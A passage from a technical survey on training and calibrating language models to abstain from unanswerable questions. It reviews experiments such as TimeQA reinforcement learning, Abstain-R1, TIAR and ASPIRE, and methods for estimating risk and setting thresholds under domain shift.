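TruthRL moved its model between datasets of factual questions, where the usual reason to abstain is that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The shift is larger when the reason to abstain also changes between the training and test questions. In experiments from 2026, such a shift almost eliminated abstention in one case and greatly increased it in another.

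### Training on questions about dates

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, which pairs long passages with more than 20,000 questions whose answers depend on a date. One question asks who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, when she had none. The right response is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, her husband from 1968. TimeQA-Easy uses explicit dates like these, while TimeQA-Hard uses vaguer ones, such as "early 1980s".

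In supervised training, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters learnt to reproduce the reference answers, including "No Answer". The researchers used reinforcement learning only on the 1.5B model and a smaller one. They first had OpenAI's o1 write out its reasoning for some of the questions and kept the examples where its final answer was right (2,119 for Easy and 1,045 for Hard). The model imitated these examples, then trained with GRPO, the algorithm behind TruthRL. Each response earned 0.5 points for using the required format, plus points for its content:

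- "No Answer" to an unanswerable question earned 1.
- An answer to an answerable question earned between 0 and 1 for overlapping with the reference answer, plus 1 for matching it exactly.
- Answering an unanswerable question or declining an answerable one earned 0.

A perfect answer is therefore worth twice as much as a correct abstention. Even a model that never misreads a passage should abstain only if the question is more than two-thirds likely to be unanswerable.

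### From TimeQA to SQuAD, MMLU and HellaSwag

The researchers tested the models on 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, including 1,531 that cannot be answered from the passage. They also took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and HellaSwag and made 12% of them unanswerable by removing the right option. They removed a random wrong option from the rest, so that every question had three options and the models could not identify the unanswerable ones by counting.

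This table converts their counts into rates. The trained models all learnt from TimeQA-Easy. The multiple-choice rates assume 240 unanswerable and 1,760 answerable questions per dataset, based on the 12% share of unanswerable questions.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable declined | SQuAD 2.0, answerable declined | HellaSwag, unanswerable declined | HellaSwag, answerable declined | MMLU, unanswerable declined | MMLU, answerable declined |
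|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 82.7% | 71.3% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| 1.5B, supervised | 68.7% | 45.3% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 7B, untrained | 12.6% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| 7B, supervised | 69.4% | 22.5% | 13.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% | 5.2% |

On SQuAD 2.0, supervised training raised the 7B model's correct abstentions from 193 to 1,062 and its incorrect ones from 19 to 330. The model chose correctly whether to answer or abstain on 73% of the questions, up from 55%. On TimeQA-Easy, its exact-match accuracy fell from 8.9% to 3.7%, although its answers overlapped more with the reference answers.

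Zhou and colleagues write that correct abstentions rose consistently for both model sizes, but the 1.5B model's fell on SQuAD 2.0, from 1,266 to 1,052. The untrained model had also declined 1,047 answerable questions, so it replied "No Answer" to 77% of all questions. The model still improved, because training reduced wrongful abstentions more than correct ones and widened the gap between the two rates from 11 to 23 percentage points.

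After reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model declined only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions. When asked which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy, it answered "Netherlands", although the passage says the symbol is often used there. Yet a model trained in this way declined 38% of the unanswerable questions in TimeQA-Easy, a set of questions about dates.

Supervised training had much less effect on the multiple-choice questions than on SQuAD 2.0. Training on TimeQA-Hard raised the 7B model's correct abstentions to 67.3% on SQuAD 2.0, but only from 2.9% to 3.3% on HellaSwag and from 7.1% to 7.5% on MMLU. A likely explanation is that in both TimeQA and SQuAD 2.0, a model should decline when the passage lacks the answer. On the altered MMLU questions, a model has to notice that every option is wrong, which is hard unless it knows the answer. HellaSwag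 asks for the most plausible ending to a scene, so a model can still choose the best of the remaining options. Kamiński and colleagues' probes also transferred most reliably between datasets with the same reason to abstain.

### The share of unanswerable questions in training

Only 12.4% of the training questions in TimeQA-Easy are unanswerable. The model trained on this mix declined 123 of the 322 unanswerable test questions (38%) and 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones (9%), so Zhou and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they say it largely ignored abstention. They then discarded answerable questions until half of the training set was unanswerable, and the resulting model declined every test question.

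The reward helps to explain both results. Judging by its test scores, the model trained on the original mix earned about 1.04 points per answerable question, apart from the format points. At that level of accuracy, the two simplest strategies would earn roughly:

| Share of unanswerable questions | Always answering | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

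With the original mix, a model can earn most of the available points without learning to abstain. With an equal mix, always answering and always abstaining earn almost the same once the model answers well. Earlier in training, when its answers are worse, always abstaining earns more. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and training stalls, much as in the collapse that Che and colleagues studied. The balanced training set was also only about a quarter of the original size, so the model had fewer chances to learn to answer.

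### Abstain-R1 and a more varied training set

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used a share of unanswerable questions between these two extremes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to decline flawed questions and explain what was wrong with them. The model first imitated about 4,600 examples that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from questions in 12 of AbstentionBench's datasets. About half of these questions were unanswerable. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on SUM, the altered competition mathematics problems, with about 30% unanswerable.

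A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and declining an answerable problem −1, in addition to a point for format. Declining an unanswerable problem earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if another model judged the explanation correct. With 30% of problems unanswerable, a model that always abstained would lose at least 0.4 points per problem on average, not counting the format point, so the reward discourages always abstaining. But it doesn't train the model to decline when it lacks knowledge, because a wrong answer to an answerable problem earns more than an abstention.

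The table compares the original model with the trained one, also called Abstain-R1:

| Questions | Unanswerable declined, before | Unanswerable declined, after | Answerable declined, before | Answerable declined, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstain-Test (datasets used in training)** | | | | |
| Mathematics | 6.4% | 68.6% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Biology | 20.0% | 82.0% | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| Social bias | 10.0% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 21.0% |
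| Reading comprehension | 2.5% | 76.0% | 23.5% | 29.0% |
| Fact-checking | 12.0% | 73.0% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| World knowledge | 20.5% | 58.5% | 21.5% | 39.0% |
| Medicine | 0.0% | 53.0% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Ethics | 8.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| **Benchmarks not used in training** | | | | |
| PopQA | 35.8% | 60.6% | 8.6% | 12.0% |
| Carnatic music | 39.7% | 45.5% | 35.4% | 38.9% |
| MMLU | 15.0% | 14.6% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
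| SelfAware | 82.3% | 91.4% | – | – |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's abstention transfers beyond the domains it trained on. The upper part of the table can't show this, because Abstain-Test uses new questions from the same datasets as the supervised training and from SUM. In the lower part, the PopQA result is good evidence of transfer, since correct abstentions rose by 25 points and wrongful ones by only 3. On Carnatic music, a subject chosen for its obscurity, the two rates rose by similar amounts, so the model mostly became more cautious. On MMLU, correct abstentions fell slightly, although Liang and colleagues write in the text that they rose.

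The SelfAware result is harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues don't report how many answerable questions the model declined. The training data also included KUQ, whose unanswerable questions are worded much like SelfAware's.

Stronger evidence of transfer comes from an ablated version of Abstain-R1 that skipped the supervised stage and learnt only from mathematics problems. It declined 65.1% of Abstain-Test's unanswerable questions and 12.5% of its answerable ones. Mathematics makes up about a third of the benchmark, so even if this version had declined every unanswerable mathematics problem, it would still have declined about 48% of the unanswerable questions in other subjects, compared with 11% for the original model. It correctly explained the flaw in only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full Abstain-R1.

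But the original model's rates look too low. It supposedly declined 18.8% of the answerable questions in Abstain-Test but only 9.4% of the unanswerable ones. The scoring may have missed refusals that weren't in the expected format. If so, some of the gain could come from learning that format. This is supported by a test in which putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions to 59.2%.

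### Five methods trained on CRAG

*TIAR* tests a different kind of transfer. It trains models on 656 CRAG questions that all have right answers, so they learn to decline only when they don't know the answer. It then tests them on AbstentionBench, where most of the questions they should decline have no good answer for any model. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with five methods, including R-Tuning, TruthRL and their own, also called TIAR.

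TIAR uses TruthRL's rewards and normal GRPO advantages, but adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. With 1 right answer, 5 errors and 2 abstentions, p is 1/6 and each abstention's advantage rises by 0.67, while with 5 right answers and 1 error it falls by 0.67. The researchers first tried changing the reward instead, but this weakened the training signal from rare right answers to hard questions and lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points.

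The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that the trained models declined:

| Dataset | Llama, R-Tuning | Llama, TruthRL | Llama, TIAR | Qwen3, R-Tuning | Qwen3, TruthRL | Qwen3, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Known Unknowns | 95.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BBQ | 90.6% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| FreshQA | 66.1% | 75.7% | 75.1% | 84.2% | 82.5% | 81.4% |
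| KUQ, controversial questions | 67.7% | 66.5% | 69.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| UMWP | 60.7% | 65.5% | 63.8% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| QAQA | 45.6% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 90.2% | 87.7% | 89.5% |

The base model usually mattered far more than the training method. On QAQA, which tests questionable assumptions, all three Llama versions declined less than half of the unanswerable questions, while all three Qwen3 versions declined almost 90%. The paper doesn't report results for the untrained models in the same setup, so it is unclear how much any of the methods helped. In the original AbstentionBench tests, untrained Llama 3.1 8B averaged 53% on false premises and 69% on missing context. Those averages include other datasets, but they provide no evidence that training on CRAG led to a large gain on QAQA or UMWP.

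The paper reports that TIAR had the best F1 scores in five of six categories. On the six datasets in the table, this is true only if a win or tie with either base model counts. TIAR came first or tied for first on two of the six with Llama and on three with Qwen3. In a single training run, it beat TruthRL on 17 of the benchmark's 31 subsets, which is close to an even split.

R-Tuning also behaved very differently in *TIAR* than in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on CRAG declined 91% of GSM8K's problems. *TIAR* used the same base model and labelling rule, but its model declined hardly any answerable problems in UMWP, which also tests school mathematics. More than 99% of its abstentions there were appropriate. Differences in fine-tuning may explain this, since Wei and colleagues' model had also lost most of its ability to solve the problems.

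### Possible reasons for the different results

Training on varied questions probably helps, but the clearest evidence comes from probes, which leave the language model unchanged. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) compared probes trained on one dataset with a probe trained on an equal mix of two, αNLI (common-sense reasoning) and MuSiQue, keeping the total number of examples the same. On HellaSwag, which was in neither training set, the mixed data reduced the share of answerable questions that the system wrongly declined from 26.9% to 9.9%. The mixed-data probe's built-in cutoff also worked as well on HellaSwag as a recalibrated one, so varied training can improve the cutoff as well as the ranking.

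*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found a smaller benefit from varied training data for models that read text in images. On average, agreement between repeated answers transferred better than trained probes, but a probe trained on the most varied dataset did slightly better than agreement, with an abstention accuracy of 0.675 on other datasets. Variety matters less when the domains are similar. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes trained on either GSM8K or the harder mathematics problems of OlympiadBench still beat every baseline when tested on the other.

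Lack of variety can't fully explain why the TimeQA model stopped abstaining, because the version of Abstain-R1 trained only on mathematics did abstain in other subjects. The share of unanswerable questions and the reward are more likely causes. When Liang and colleagues removed all unanswerable questions from training, their model declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test. Removing the penalty for declining answerable problems raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 68.1% to 82.4%, but also raised the share of answerable ones it declined from 20.4% to 36.2%.

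Zhou and colleagues' training choices may have added to the problem. They kept only the reasoning examples where o1 gave the right final answer. If o1 often answered questions it should have declined, this filter would have removed many examples of abstention. Their reinforcement learning also used ten times the learning rate of Abstain-R1 and TIAR, which may have changed the model's behaviour on unrelated questions more.

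Model size may matter too. In the supervised runs on TimeQA-Easy, the gap between correct and wrongful abstentions on SQuAD 2.0 grew by 36 points for the 7B model and 12 for the 1.5B model. But the researchers didn't use reinforcement learning on the 7B model, so it is unknown whether a larger model would have kept abstaining after that training.

The definition of abstention also differs between these experiments. Zhou and colleagues count only "No Answer", while AbstentionBench also accepts a corrected premise or an answer with a clear caveat. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) includes questions about additions to the video game *Minecraft* that are too recent to appear in the documents the models can search. When asked about one of these, copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed. The paper counts this as an error, because an item's absence from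 old documents doesn't show that it doesn't exist. Under this rule, turning on reasoning without document search lowered correct abstentions by an average of 14 percentage points across 13 models. The findings about reasoning changed when the researchers counted such denials as abstentions. A different scoring rule could therefore reverse the ranking of a model trained to say "I don't know" and one trained to challenge false premises.

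## Adapting abstention to a new domain with unlabelled questions or a few labels

The trained models in those experiments were tested on the new kinds of question without any preparation. In practice, a developer soon has a log of questions from the new domain and can pay someone to check some of the answers.

### Unlabelled questions show coverage but not risk

Running the system on unlabelled questions gives a score for each one, so the developer can calculate the coverage at any threshold. The scores don't show how many of the answers are wrong. In the earlier made-up example, the familiar and unfamiliar domains had identical scores, so no calculation on the scores alone could show that risk at the same threshold was 4% in one and 30% in the other.

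To estimate risk without labels, a developer has to assume something about how errors relate to the data they can observe. Under one common assumption, called covariate shift, the new domain has a different mix of questions, but each kind of question is as hard as before. The developer can then reweight labelled source questions to match the new mix.

Suppose a developer has checked 100 answers above the threshold in the source domain. Of the 80 with short passages, 8 are wrong, and of the 20 with long passages, 8 are wrong, so the risk is 16%. In the new domain, 30% of the questions above the threshold have short passages and 70% have long ones. Each short-passage answer therefore gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each long-passage answer gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted errors add up to 8 × 0.375 + 8 × 3.5 = 31, so the estimated risk in the new domain is 31%.

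This estimate fails if long-passage questions in the new domain are also harder for some other reason. Reweighting by MaxProb alone, for example, would have failed for BERT in the 2020 experiment, because answers with the same MaxProb were less accurate outside SQuAD. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of question missing from the source data, such as false-premise questions when the labels come from a quiz site. And it makes the estimate depend mostly on a few labels. The 31% depends mainly on the 20 long-passage answers, and 8 errors in 20 are compatible with a true risk from about 22% to 61%.

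*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) instead assumes that the share of questions scoring above a fixed cutoff equals the model's accuracy in both domains. Its method, Average Thresholded Confidence, sets the cutoff using labelled source data. If the model is right on 80% of source questions, and 80% of all source questions score above 0.4, the cutoff is 0.4. If 62% of the unlabelled target questions score above 0.4, the estimated accuracy there is 62%.

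The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but the tests used mostly image data and no question answering. The method works only if scores fall along with accuracy. BERT's MaxProb fell much less than its accuracy on unfamiliar questions, so the estimate would probably have been too high. In the made-up example, the method would estimate the same accuracy for both domains, although the true figures are 88% and 57.5%. It also estimates accuracy over all questions, while a developer needs the risk among the questions above the threshold. Garg and colleagues proved that, in general, finding a model's accuracy without labels from the new domain is as hard as finding the best possible model for that domain. Any method that does so therefore relies on assumptions about the shift, stated or not.

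Some theoretical work avoids these assumptions by letting the system abstain more. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes PQ learning, a framework in which a developer has labelled examples from a source distribution P and unlabelled ones from a target distribution Q. The goal is to make few errors on Q and refuse few examples from P, however different the two sets of inputs are. This goal doesn't limit refusals on Q, so a system can meet it by refusing every target question if those questions look nothing like the source ones.

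### Detecting a shift without measuring its harm

A system can at least detect a shift from unlabelled questions. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to use this information with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models chose from fixed lists of options in tasks ranging from MMLU questions to sorting bank customers' messages. For each input, the researchers measured how far the model's internal representation of the text was from those of the nearest source examples.

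Used alone, this distance hardly predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Adding it to a risk predictor trained partly on two outside datasets made the system exceed its risk limits more often. The researchers explain that the predictor learnt to treat unfamiliar inputs as likely errors, which was true of only some new datasets. Applying a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs instead changed little.

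A different detector compared how often the model chose each option in a window of 50 decisions with how often it normally chose that option. It caught 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequency that detectors based on confidence or distance missed. But such changes may be harmless. When some news topics became much rarer, the smaller model was still right on 89% to 90% of news items. Its average across all its source tasks was 78.5%, though most of those tasks were harder. The detector also needs a fixed list of options, so it can't be used for questions with free-form answers.

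Labels from other domains were more useful than these signals. Saeed and colleagues chose one threshold using source data and another using the two outside datasets, both with a 10% limit on risk. They applied the stricter threshold to every input. With the larger model, risk exceeded 10% in 2 of 27 tests (nine new datasets with three training runs each), compared with 6 for their main method, while coverage fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. They noticed this rule only after seeing the results, so they say it still needs to be confirmed. They also state that no rule can guarantee a risk limit under unseen shifts.

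### What fifty labels can establish

With labels from the target domain, a developer doesn't have to guess how errors relate to scores. Suppose the developer keeps the old threshold, draws 50 of the system's answers at random in the new domain, and finds that 10 are wrong. The estimated risk is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. If the limit is 15%, these labels don't show whether the system meets it. With 40 errors in 200 answers, the interval would narrow only to 15% to 26%, because halving its width takes about four times as many labels.

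Showing that risk is below a limit takes more labels than roughly estimating the risk. To be 95% confident that risk is below 10%, a developer needs 29 checked answers with no errors, because a system with 10% risk would answer 29 questions correctly only 0.9²⁹ = 4.7% of the time. If one answer is wrong, the developer needs 46 in total. A 5% limit requires 59 answers with no errors.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test to set thresholds for models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The method can set a separate threshold for each group of questions, but it skips groups with fewer than 30 labelled examples because very small groups can't pass the test even with no errors.

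Even with several hundred labels, risk can exceed the limit more often than intended. Salem and colleagues used about 586 questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, to set a single threshold for Qwen3-4B and tested it on the rest of ARC, so there was no shift. Risk exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of trials, although the method aims for at most 5%. They blame the small number of labels. Another likely cause is that the method tries 100 thresholds on the same labels and keeps the loosest one that passes, which makes it more likely that a threshold passes by chance. Some trials may also have exceeded the limit because of chance variation in the test questions. With separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, risk stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8%. With a single threshold, risk exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when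 the mix of easy and hard questions changed after calibration.

Saeed and colleagues propose thresholds on one half of the labels and test them on the other half, from strictest to loosest, until one fails. This guards against thresholds that look good only by chance, but it can be very cautious. With a 5% limit, no threshold passed in four of six runs on source data. In a fifth run, the strictest threshold failed and ended the search, although looser ones would have passed. The system therefore declined nearly every question, which kept it within the limit but was not useful.

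All these calculations assume that the labels are right. Early in their work, Terven and colleagues had people check 150 graded responses and found 11 correct answers that exact matching had rejected, plus 11 unclear cases. If 3 of the 10 errors in the example were grading mistakes, the estimated risk would be 14% instead of 20%. However, on the Google search questions where their abstention rule had scored below zero, partially correcting the grades still didn't establish that the rule was better than always declining.

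### A new calibrator from a few hundred labels

A few hundred labels may also be enough to train a new confidence score, which can improve the ranking of answers as well as the threshold. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Xi Ye and Greg Durrett did this for a question answering model that developers can run but not retrain, such as one behind a paid API. Their score uses the word weights described earlier, which are found by hiding parts of the input and recording how the prediction changes.

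Each calibrator was trained on labels from the dataset it was tested on. The table gives the area under the curve of answer quality against coverage (higher is better). Answer quality is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer partly overlaps with the reference answer.

| Target dataset | MaxProb | Seven older features, 100 labels | Seven older features, 500 labels | Word weights, 100 labels | Word weights, 300 labels | Word weights, 500 labels |
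|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 74.8 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.2 |

With 100 labels, the older features did worse than MaxProb on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA, so a badly chosen calibrator can waste labels or make abstention worse. Word weights beat MaxProb on every dataset, but by less than a point on those two. They gained much more on SQuAD-Adv, where every passage contains the same kind of trap. On the quarter of SQuAD-Adv questions each method was most confident about, average F1 was 92.3 with word weights and 72.4 with MaxProb.

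What the calibrator learnt in one domain sometimes helped in another. It scored 77.9 on TriviaQA when trained on HotpotQA, and 77.0 on HotpotQA when trained on TriviaQA, both more than a point above MaxProb. When trained on SQuAD-Adv, it scored about 4 points below MaxProb on both datasets. A developer who labels questions from a domain where errors have one unusual cause may therefore get a calibrator that performs poorly in other domains.

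If the developer can retrain the answering model, the same 500 examples may be more useful for fine-tuning it than for training a calibrator. With fine-tuning and MaxProb, the area was 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above the calibrator's, but on TriviaQA it was 77.6, about a point below the calibrator's. The results differ because fine-tuning improved the answers less on TriviaQA, where average F1 rose only from 62.1 to 64.0, compared with 68.0 to 84.3 on SQuAD-Adv and 66.3 to 70.8 on HotpotQA.

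To train a calibrator, someone only has to judge whether the model's answer is right, while fine-tuning requires the correct answer. However, using Ye and Durrett's calibrator takes a lot of computation, because the answering model has to run on many altered copies of every question.

### Choosing which examples to label

So far the labelled examples were a random sample. Under active learning, the developer instead picks the examples whose labels should help most. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *ASPEST*, combined this with selective prediction. Their method needs a classifier trained on source data, the full set of unlabelled target examples, and a budget of labels that it spends in ten equal batches:

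1. Make five copies of the classifier and train each a little further on source data, in a different random order. At regular intervals, record every copy's predicted probabilities for all target examples. The average of these records is the checkpoint ensemble.
2. For each target example, subtract the ensemble's second-highest probability from its highest. Ask a person to label the examples with the smallest differences. An example with 0.45 and 0.43 for its top two classes comes before one with 0.60 and 0.30.
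3. Discard the old average and fine-tune each copy on all the labels bought so far, together with source data. Record new predictions during this training.
4. Collect the target examples to which the new ensemble gives a top probability of at least 0.9 but below 1. Train each copy to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities on a random subset of them. This is self-training, because the models learn from their own predictions.
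5. Continue recording predictions, then return to step 2 for the next batch.

At the end, the ensemble's most probable class is the answer and its probability is the confidence score.

The checkpoints and self-training are meant to limit overconfidence. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred doubtful examples can become very sure of its answers to the rest, including wrong ones. Averaging over several checkpoints reduces this overconfidence. In self-training, an example with a probability of 0.92 keeps that value as its target, so the models don't learn to treat a probable answer as certain.

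Amazon Review is the only text dataset among the named results, and the task is to predict a product rating from a review using RoBERTa. The table gives the results with 500 labels. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve is accuracy averaged over all coverage levels. It is the accuracy counterpart of AURC, so higher is better.

| Method | Area under accuracy-coverage curve | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
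|---|---|---|
| One model, random labels | 72.7 | 13.7% |
| Five models, random labels | 76.2 | 34.4% |
| Five models, labels for the least confident predictions | 76.6 | 35.1% |
| ASPEST | 77.7 | 38.4% |

Most of the improvement over a single model came from using five models. Choosing the least confident examples instead of random ones added only 0.4 points of area, and the rest of ASPEST added another 1.1. On this dataset, choosing examples carefully mattered less than improving the confidence score.

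The main image test showed a much larger improvement. A classifier trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) was right on only 24.7% of photographed house numbers (SVHN). With 100 labels, ASPEST reached an area of 88.8%, compared with 79.4% for the best competing method. Much of the gain came from self-training, without which the area was 78.1%. With 1,000 labels, the system could accept 94.9% of the photographs at 90% accuracy, whereas the original classifier could accept almost none.

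None of ASPEST's six datasets involves question answering, and the method doesn't transfer to it easily. The difference between the top two classes is easy to compute when classifying ten digits, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. ASPEST also sees the whole test set before it answers anything, which suits a batch of stored questions better than a live service. There is little direct evidence on adapting abstention in question answering. Most tests of these methods use image or text classification, and the clearest question answering results come from BERT and RoBERTa, which pick answers out of a passage.

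Active learning deliberately selects examples the model is unsure about for labelling, so their error rate is a poor estimate of risk at the chosen threshold. A developer still needs a separate random sample to check the final system.

### Spending two thousand labels on better answers

Kamath and colleagues got a lower AURC by adding 2,000 target examples to BERT's training data than by training a calibrator on them (16.35 compared with 17.87), the reverse of their result for other outside data. The reversal makes sense given how much target examples improved BERT's answers:

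| Target dataset | Accuracy, trained on SQuAD | Accuracy, with 2,000 target examples added |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| HotpotQA | 44.9% | 53.6% |
| Natural Questions | 42.8% | 54.9% |
| SearchQA | 18.0% | 59.8% |

Based on these accuracies, retraining lowers the best possible AURC on the mixture from 9.64 to about 6.2. The retrained model with MaxProb is about 10.1 points above its best possible AURC, while the original model with the calibrator is 8.2 points above its own. The calibrator therefore still ranks answers better, but retraining achieves the lower AURC because more of the answers are right.

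The gains behind that average vary widely between datasets. SearchQA alone accounts for about three-fifths of the total gain in accuracy, and retraining barely helped on TriviaQA, as Ye and Durrett also found with 500 examples. A developer can easily check whether retraining helps by retraining on part of the labels and measuring accuracy on the rest. If accuracy hardly improves, the remaining labels may be more useful for training a calibrator. Kamath and colleagues didn't test a calibrator on top of a retrained model, which could have combined both gains.

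### Adapting the answers and the confidence score together

*Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) introduces ASPIRE, which uses the same labels for both purposes. It keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains two soft prompts, each a string of 50 adjustable vectors fed into the model alongside the text. The first improves the model's answers. The researchers then freeze it, have the model generate ten likely answers to each training question, and mark each one right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. They train the second prompt on these examples to predict whether an answer is correct. This prompt comes after the answer, so it can't change it.

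The final score combines the two parts:

score = 0.75 × ln(length-adjusted probability of the answer) + 0.25 × ln(probability of "correct")

An answer with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 scores −0.47, while one with 0.7 and 0.9 scores −0.29 and ranks higher, although the model assigned its wording a lower probability (0.7 rather than 0.8).

These are the results for OPT-2.7B, a small language model from 2022. CoQA contains questions asked in conversation about a passage.

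| Method | CoQA, area under accuracy-coverage curve | CoQA, AUROC | SQuAD, area under accuracy-coverage curve | SQuAD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, semantic entropy | 76.3 | 0.710 | 51.5 | 0.684 |
| ASPIRE, 1,000 examples | 80.9 | 0.670 | 85.4 | 0.714 |
| ASPIRE, 2,000 examples | 85.7 | 0.737 | 88.3 | 0.757 |
| First prompt only, 50,000 examples, semantic entropy | 91.2 | 0.746 | 93.2 | 0.765 |
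| ASPIRE, 50,000 examples | 92.6 | 0.803 | 94.7 | 0.826 |

With 1,000 examples, ASPIRE ranked CoQA answers worse than the original model with semantic entropy did, but its area was larger because more of its answers were right. Its ranking improved with more data. These results agree with Kamath and colleagues' finding that target labels first improve the answers. They are only indirect evidence about domain shift, because the researchers trained and tested on the same dataset each time and started from a general language model rather than one already trained on a source task.

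Any such retraining changes the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. TAPS likewise had to fit a new probe to each trained model. For each new domain, Saeed and colleagues (2026) used 300 labelled examples for training and another 260 for checks, including 160 to set a threshold. They kept an update only if it significantly improved accuracy on held-out examples and lost at most 5 points on earlier domains.

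On the smaller Qwen3 model, this gave 70.5% average accuracy after four stages and beat the other training methods in every run. On the larger model, the check rejected useful updates, and accuracy ended 0.4 to 1.4 points below the other methods. In the one run with reported figures, the smaller model's risk on the original tasks was 11.6% after the last stage, even though the researchers had reset the threshold for a 10% limit.
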